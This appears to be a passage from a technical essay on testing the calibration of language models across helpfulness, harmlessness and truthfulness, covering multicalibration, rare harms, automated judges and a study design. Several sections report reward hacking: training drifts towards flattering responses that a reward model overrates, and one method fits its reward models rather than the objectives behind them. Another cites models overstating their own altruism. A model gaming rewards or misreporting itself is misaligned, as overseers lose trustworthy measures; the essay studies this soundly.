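A cheap version of the remedy takes the vote of one randomly chosen rater per response as the outcome. A model that correctly predicts the vote shares is then calibrated in the ordinary sense, so ECE can be used again. However, single votes aren't enough to tell whether cases are clear or contested, as the third column of the table illustrates.

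The distance needs many votes per response. With only one, it becomes the absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule, although Baan and colleagues call the distance one. The squared error in the Brier score is proper. To estimate a realistic upper limit on performance, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used those shares as predictions. These were far closer to the full vote shares than RoBERTa's predictions were, although the comparison is slightly generous because the 20 votes were among the 100. Collecting 20 votes on each of three objectives would take 60 judgements per response.

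### Separate probabilities and the joint probability

A model can be calibrated on each objective and still be wrong about how often a response meets all of them, just as calibrated reward models can add up to a miscalibrated total. If a share a of some responses is helpful and a share b is harmless, the share that is both has these limits:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

With both shares at 90%, the joint rate can be anywhere from 80% to 90%. It depends on whether the two kinds of failure fall on the same responses:

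| Failures per 100 responses | Unhelpful only | Harmful only | Unhelpful and harmful | Meets both objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Independent | 9 | 9 | 1 | 81 |
| Never together | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for these two objectives. A needless refusal is harmless but unhelpful, while a thorough answer to a dangerous request is harmful because it is useful. If a model meets each of three objectives 90% of the time, it could meet all three together anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 73%.

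These limits assume that both 90% rates hold among the same responses, which separate calibration doesn't guarantee. For example, half of the responses with a helpfulness confidence of 0.9 might also have a harmlessness confidence of 0.9. If 80% of that half and 100% of the other half are helpful, the helpfulness confidence is calibrated overall. If harmlessness follows the same pattern, only 80% of the responses with both confidences at 0.9 are helpful and only 80% are harmless, so between 60% and 80% of them are both helpful and harmless.

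The best remedy is to treat passing all three objectives as one outcome. The same rater judges the same response on all three and records a 1 only if it passes every one, and the model gives a single probability for that outcome. This turns the problem back into ordinary calibration, which a few thousand labels can test. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* already does part of the data collection by generating one response and calculating all its metrics on it, but separate metrics don't show how often the same response passes on all of them.

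A single joint probability that a response meets every objective doesn't show which objective it might fail. A value of 0.7 could mean a 30% chance of an unnecessary refusal or a 30% chance of dangerous instructions. If the model overestimates one risk and underestimates the other, the errors can cancel in the joint probability.

### The cost of checking every combination

A researcher could instead keep the three confidence values and check the joint rate for each combination. Ten bins per objective make 1,000 cells. If the true rate in a cell is 90%, an estimate from 100 labelled responses has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Getting 100 responses in every cell takes 100,000 labelled responses for one prompt setting, and 400,000 for four settings with 0, 1, 4 and 8 examples.

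Even these totals assume that the responses spread evenly over the cells. Models tend to give similar, high confidence values, so most responses would fall into a few cells. If a cell receives one response in 10,000, the researcher needs about a million responses to get 100 in that cell.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a compromise between one overall check and a separate check of every cell. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it to protect groups of people, such as qualified loan applicants from a poor community, against inaccurate predictions. It requires calibration within every group in a collection chosen in advance:

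|P(outcome = 1 | confidence = v, group g) − v| ≤ α, for every v and every g

The groups can overlap, and the full definition exempts a small share of cases. The algorithm searches for a group and a confidence level at which the observed rate differs too much from the confidence. It corrects the confidence of those cases and repeats the search until no large gap remains.

In a simple version, each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of responses it affects times the squared gap between their confidence and their pass rate. Suppose 10% of all responses are medical responses with a confidence of 0.9, and only 70% of these pass. Changing their confidence to 0.7 lowers the Brier score by 0.10 × 0.2² = 0.004. The score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

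Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, applied this to the correctness of answers by Qwen3-8B. They started with groups based on the topic of the question, then added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. A second language model sorted the reasoning into these groups. Their example from computer security shows what topic groups alone can miss:

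| Answers with 70% to 80% confidence | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Other reasoning | 76.4% | 90.6% |

The first line would pass almost any calibration test. But when the model had weighed several answers (about 39% of cases, inferred from these figures), its confidence was 26 points too high. Fedorova and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so the 26-point gap isn't typical. On four data sets, adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topic groups alone, while calibration across topics stayed about the same.

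The method also lowered the Brier score for detecting unsafe responses. It works with any yes-or-no property, so it should also work with a label for "helpful, harmless and truthful", though that is an inference from the method rather than a reported result. Useful groups would include the subject, the number of examples in the prompt, and whether the response is a refusal. The researcher could also group responses by whether the separate confidence on each objective is high or low, which would check the main combinations without creating a thousand cells.

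Multicalibration gives no guarantee for a group that was not included, and it can allow large errors in small groups that were. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) weights each group's error by the group's size, so a group with 1% of the responses has a weighted error of at most 0.01. A target of 0.01 would therefore allow the model's confidence in that group to be completely wrong. Requests about weapons or self-harm could easily form such a group.

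The required data also grows quickly. For an error of at most ε, the paper proves that ordinary calibration needs a number of samples proportional to about ε⁻², and multicalibration about ε⁻³ when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) cites an extension to several probabilities at once, where d probabilities need about ε^−(d+2). The table shows these powers without constants or logarithmic factors, so only the growth is meaningful:

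| Requirement | Growth | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of one probability | ε⁻² | 100 | 400 |
| Multicalibration of one probability | ε⁻³ | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration of three probabilities | ε⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 3,200,000 |

Intuitively, the exponents arise because estimating one rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² labels, and dividing d probabilities into steps of ε makes 1/ε^d cells. With ε = 0.1 and three objectives, this gives the same 1,000 cells and 100 labels per cell as before. Ordinary calibration needs so few labels because a model can achieve it by always reporting the average rate.

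These are worst-case results for learning a predictor, and checking a finished one may take less data. When the groups are few and fixed, the data requirement returns to ε⁻², although the constant can double with each added group. Testing a short list of important groups is therefore far more practical than trying to cover them all.

### Rare harms

A test can miss a harm that occurs once in a thousand responses. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 0.001 and n is 3,000, this chance is about 5%. Three thousand trials without a harm establish, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.1%. An assistant that answers a million requests a day could still produce almost 1,000 harmful responses daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a harm.

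Errors of this size barely affect the usual calibration metrics. If 0.1% of responses are harmful and the model is always certain that its response is harmless, its ECE and Brier score are both 0.001, which looks excellent. Three thousand trials are also too few to reliably distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. The expected numbers of harms are three and six, and at the lower rate six or more would occur about 8% of the time.

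Testing on risky requests produces enough harmful responses to study. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* tests harmlessness on 3,021 unsafe instances from BeaverTails, a safety data set. Suppose 1% of all requests are risky and 5% of the responses to them are harmful. A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain about 30 risky ones and produce one or two harmful responses, while 3,000 risky requests would produce about 150. That is enough to compare the model's stated risk with the observed rate of harm at several levels of stated risk.

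The researcher can then multiply the 5% harm rate by the 1% share of risky requests to estimate that 0.05% of all responses are harmful. This estimate covers only requests that someone recognised as risky. If 3,000 ordinary requests produced no harm, their harm rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would add about twice as many harmful responses as the risky requests produce.

### Training moves the responses

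Developers check a reward model on one set of responses and then use it to train an assistant that produces different ones. Training favours responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates.

A hypothetical reward model scores some responses 2 points above a standard alternative, and so predicts that 88% of raters will prefer them. In the test set, 95% of these responses are ordinary, and raters prefer them 90% of the time. The other 5% are long and flattering, and raters prefer them only 50% of the time. The overall rate is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%, so the reward model is calibrated on this test set. If training then makes 80% of the assistant's responses long and flattering, the reward model still predicts 88%, but raters prefer the responses only 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 50% = 58% of the time.

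Multicalibration would have prevented this error if the researcher had included long, flattering responses as a group. If the researcher didn't anticipate that group, the remedy is to collect new labels on the trained assistant's responses after each round of training. Keeping the tested confidence values out of the training reward also helps. Fedorova and colleagues do this so that the model has no incentive to manipulate its written reasoning.

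An easier check is to score the finished responses with reward models that were not used in training. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, did this for several methods of multi-objective alignment, including their own, MAESTRO, which stayed ahead of the others. Rewards-in-Context, which fine-tunes a model on prompts that contain target reward values, had done well under the original reward models, but its scores fell sharply under the new ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had fitted the original reward models instead of the objectives those models were meant to represent.

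A drop under a new reward model isn't always a sign of this problem, because the new model may apply a different standard. When Zeng and colleagues applied their five reward models to the same harmlessness data, the one trained on harmlessness shifted its scores in a different direction from the other four. A new reward model also can't replace human labels, because the original and new models could overrate the same responses.

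### Automated judges

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. The judge's mistakes become part of the measured outcome. Suppose a model gives a set of responses a confidence of 0.9, but only 80% of them meet all the objectives. If the judge passes every good response and half of the bad ones, it passes 80% + 10% = 90%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated although it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

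A judge may also follow the models it is supposed to check. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two language models acted as consultants and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge adopted the consultants' consensus in at least 99.5% of cases. That may be sensible when two capable models agree, but the judge then adds little independent evidence.

Researchers can correct for a judge's errors by having people label a random part of the same responses. In the example, this would show that the judge passes 100% of good responses and 50% of bad ones, which gives the true rate:

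true rate = (judge's pass rate − pass rate for bad responses) / (pass rate for good responses − pass rate for bad responses)

= (0.90 − 0.50) / (1.00 − 0.50) = 0.80

Using a judge may save only a modest amount of human labelling. With 500 human labels and no judge, the estimated rate of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the judge also scores a very large sample, and the researcher subtracts the average difference between judge and human scores on the 500 shared responses, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points. Reaching that without a judge would take about 890 human labels. A more accurate judge would save more labelling.

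A correction for the judge's errors has to match the responses it is applied to. A judge that is lenient towards confident wording will make more mistakes on high-confidence responses, and one that is accurate on truthfulness may not be on harm. The researcher therefore needs human labels for each objective and prompt setting, across the range of confidence.

### Different users and different prompts

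Users can agree about the qualities of a response but disagree about whether it is acceptable, because they weight those qualities differently. Suppose everyone scores a response 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and accepts any response with a weighted score of at least 0.7. A user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2 scores the response 0.82 and accepts it, while a user with the reverse weights scores it 0.58 and rejects it. A model's confidence that the response is "acceptable" therefore can't be judged right or wrong until the researcher specifies the user.

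One remedy is to predict the probability of each combination of passes and failures. Three objectives have eight combinations, and users could add up the probabilities of the ones they consider acceptable. A user who doesn't mind an unhelpful refusal, for example, would add the probabilities of the two combinations in which the response is harmless and truthful. But calibrating so many probabilities together takes far more data than calibrating one. It is more practical to define a few kinds of user in advance and test the confidence separately for each.

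The prompt can also change how the assistant trades off its objectives. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO to follow weights in the prompt, such as an instruction to be 80% harmless and 20% helpful. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model listed several if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights it added a reminder about licences and local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refused. The same instructions hardly changed the base model's responses. The trained model covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide, even on a pair of objectives it hadn't been trained on together.

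*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also changes objectives through the prompt. It is a separate model that rewrites an assistant's response to suit a list of objectives described in words. It improved responses on six objectives it was not trained on, as measured by win rates.

Both experiments used instructions or descriptions, so they don't directly show what solved examples do. Examples could shift the trade-off too, but this is an inference. For instance, two examples of an assistant refusing borderline requests would show the desired format, but they could also make the model more cautious.

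Suppose that with a zero-shot prompt, 90% of responses are helpful, 90% are harmless and 80% are both. If adding few-shot examples of refusals raised harmlessness to 98% and lowered helpfulness to 75%, between 73% and 75% of responses would be both. A confidence of 0.80 that a response is both helpful and harmless would be correct with the zero-shot prompt but 5 to 7 points too high with the examples. Calibration validated with a zero-shot prompt may therefore not hold with a few-shot prompt, even if the examples leave the model's knowledge unchanged.

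A researcher could separate the two effects by using the same requests with four prompts:

| Examples in the prompt | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| None | The starting point |
| Ordinary requests with answers | The effect of showing the format |
| Borderline requests with refusals | Any additional shift towards caution |
| Borderline requests with careful answers | Any additional shift towards helpfulness |

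The examples should have similar lengths and layouts, so that differences between the last two prompts come mainly from the behaviour they demonstrate.

### What current evaluations report instead

Papers on multi-objective alignment usually evaluate the trade-offs that a method achieves. A trade-off is on the Pareto front if no available alternative improves one objective without making another worse. Lee and colleagues used four metrics to compare fronts:

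- **Hypervolume** is the area, or volume with three objectives, between the front and a poor reference point. With a reference point of (0, 0), the points (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) cover an area of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.
- **Inner product** is the average weighted reward over all the tested weights, where the model receives the same weights in its prompt that the researcher uses to score it.
- **Minimum scalarized return** is the weighted reward at the weights the model serves worst.
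- **Preference gap** is the difference between the weighted rewards at the best-served and worst-served weights. Lower is better, but a model that ignores the weights can also have a small gap.

These are results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five runs. Bone Soups merges several separately trained models, and Panacea builds the weights into the model's internal parameters:

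| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst-case return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.590 | 1.320 | 0.760 | 1.161 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 | 1.124 | 0.407 | 2.003 |
| Panacea | 7.717 | 0.766 | 0.315 | 1.245 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.603 | 0.828 | 0.024 | 2.162 |

MAESTRO's high worst-case return fits its design, since it shifts training towards the weights on which the current model performs worst. On a summarization task, its advantage mostly disappeared. Its hypervolume was almost the same as Bone Soups', and its worst-case return was lower.

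None of the four metrics uses a stated probability. If MAESTRO attached a confidence of 0.99 to every response and a researcher changed it to 0.50, all the figures would stay the same, as long as the reward models scored only the response itself. A model could therefore have the best front in the table even if its stated confidence were unrelated to how often its responses are harmless.

The numbers also depend on the scale of the reward models' scores. Doubling every harmlessness score would double the hypervolume, and adding 10 to every score on both objectives would add 10 to the inner product and the worst-case return. Lee and colleagues set the reference point from the worst results among all the methods they compare, so including a worse method can raise every method's hypervolume. The figures can rank methods within one experiment, but they don't give the share of responses that meet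 any fixed standard.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) comes closer to a calibration test, though for only one objective. It compares models' predictions of their own altruism with their behaviour in test scenarios. Grok-4-fast behaved altruistically 56% of the time and overstated this by 33 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 85% of the time and understated it by 5 points. The paper proposes counting a model as well calibrated if the gap is 5 points or less. However, a single average gap doesn't measure whether a model can predict in which scenarios it will behave altruistically.

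### A validation that is feasible now

A study of realistic size could test the joint claim directly if it limited itself to one assistant, one kind of user and a short list of prompts. It could proceed as follows:

1. The researcher writes a rubric with a pass mark for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and draws 8,000 requests at random from those that users actually send.
2. The finished assistant answers each request under prompts with 0, 1, 4 and 8 examples, which makes 32,000 responses. For every response, it gives one probability that all three objectives hold.
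3. A randomly chosen person judges each response on all three objectives without seeing the confidence. Twenty people judge a subset of 500, to show how much of the uncertainty is disagreement.
4. The researcher uses half of the requests to correct the confidence values with multicalibration. The groups, fixed in advance, include subject, refusals, and high or low confidence on each objective.
5. The other half of the requests provides the test. The researcher reports the joint calibration error and the Brier score for each prompt, with paired comparisons between prompts, and the signed gap for every group.
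6. A separate sample of several thousand risky requests measures harm. The report gives an upper limit for the harm rate on these requests and another for ordinary ones.

For each prompt, ten equal-mass bins would each hold 400 test responses. This design needs far fewer than the 400,000 labels required to fill every combination of three confidence values, because the study tests one joint probability and only a few combinations. An automated judge could extend the sample, with the human labels used to check its errors.

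Suppose a bin contains 400 responses with an average confidence of 0.90, and 360 of them pass. The 95% interval for the true pass rate would be about 87% to 93%. The researcher could then claim that the assistant's 90% confidence is accurate to within about 3 points for requests of this kind, under this prompt and rubric, as judged by a randomly chosen rater. If the assistant's version or the set of examples changed, the researcher would need a new sample of labels.
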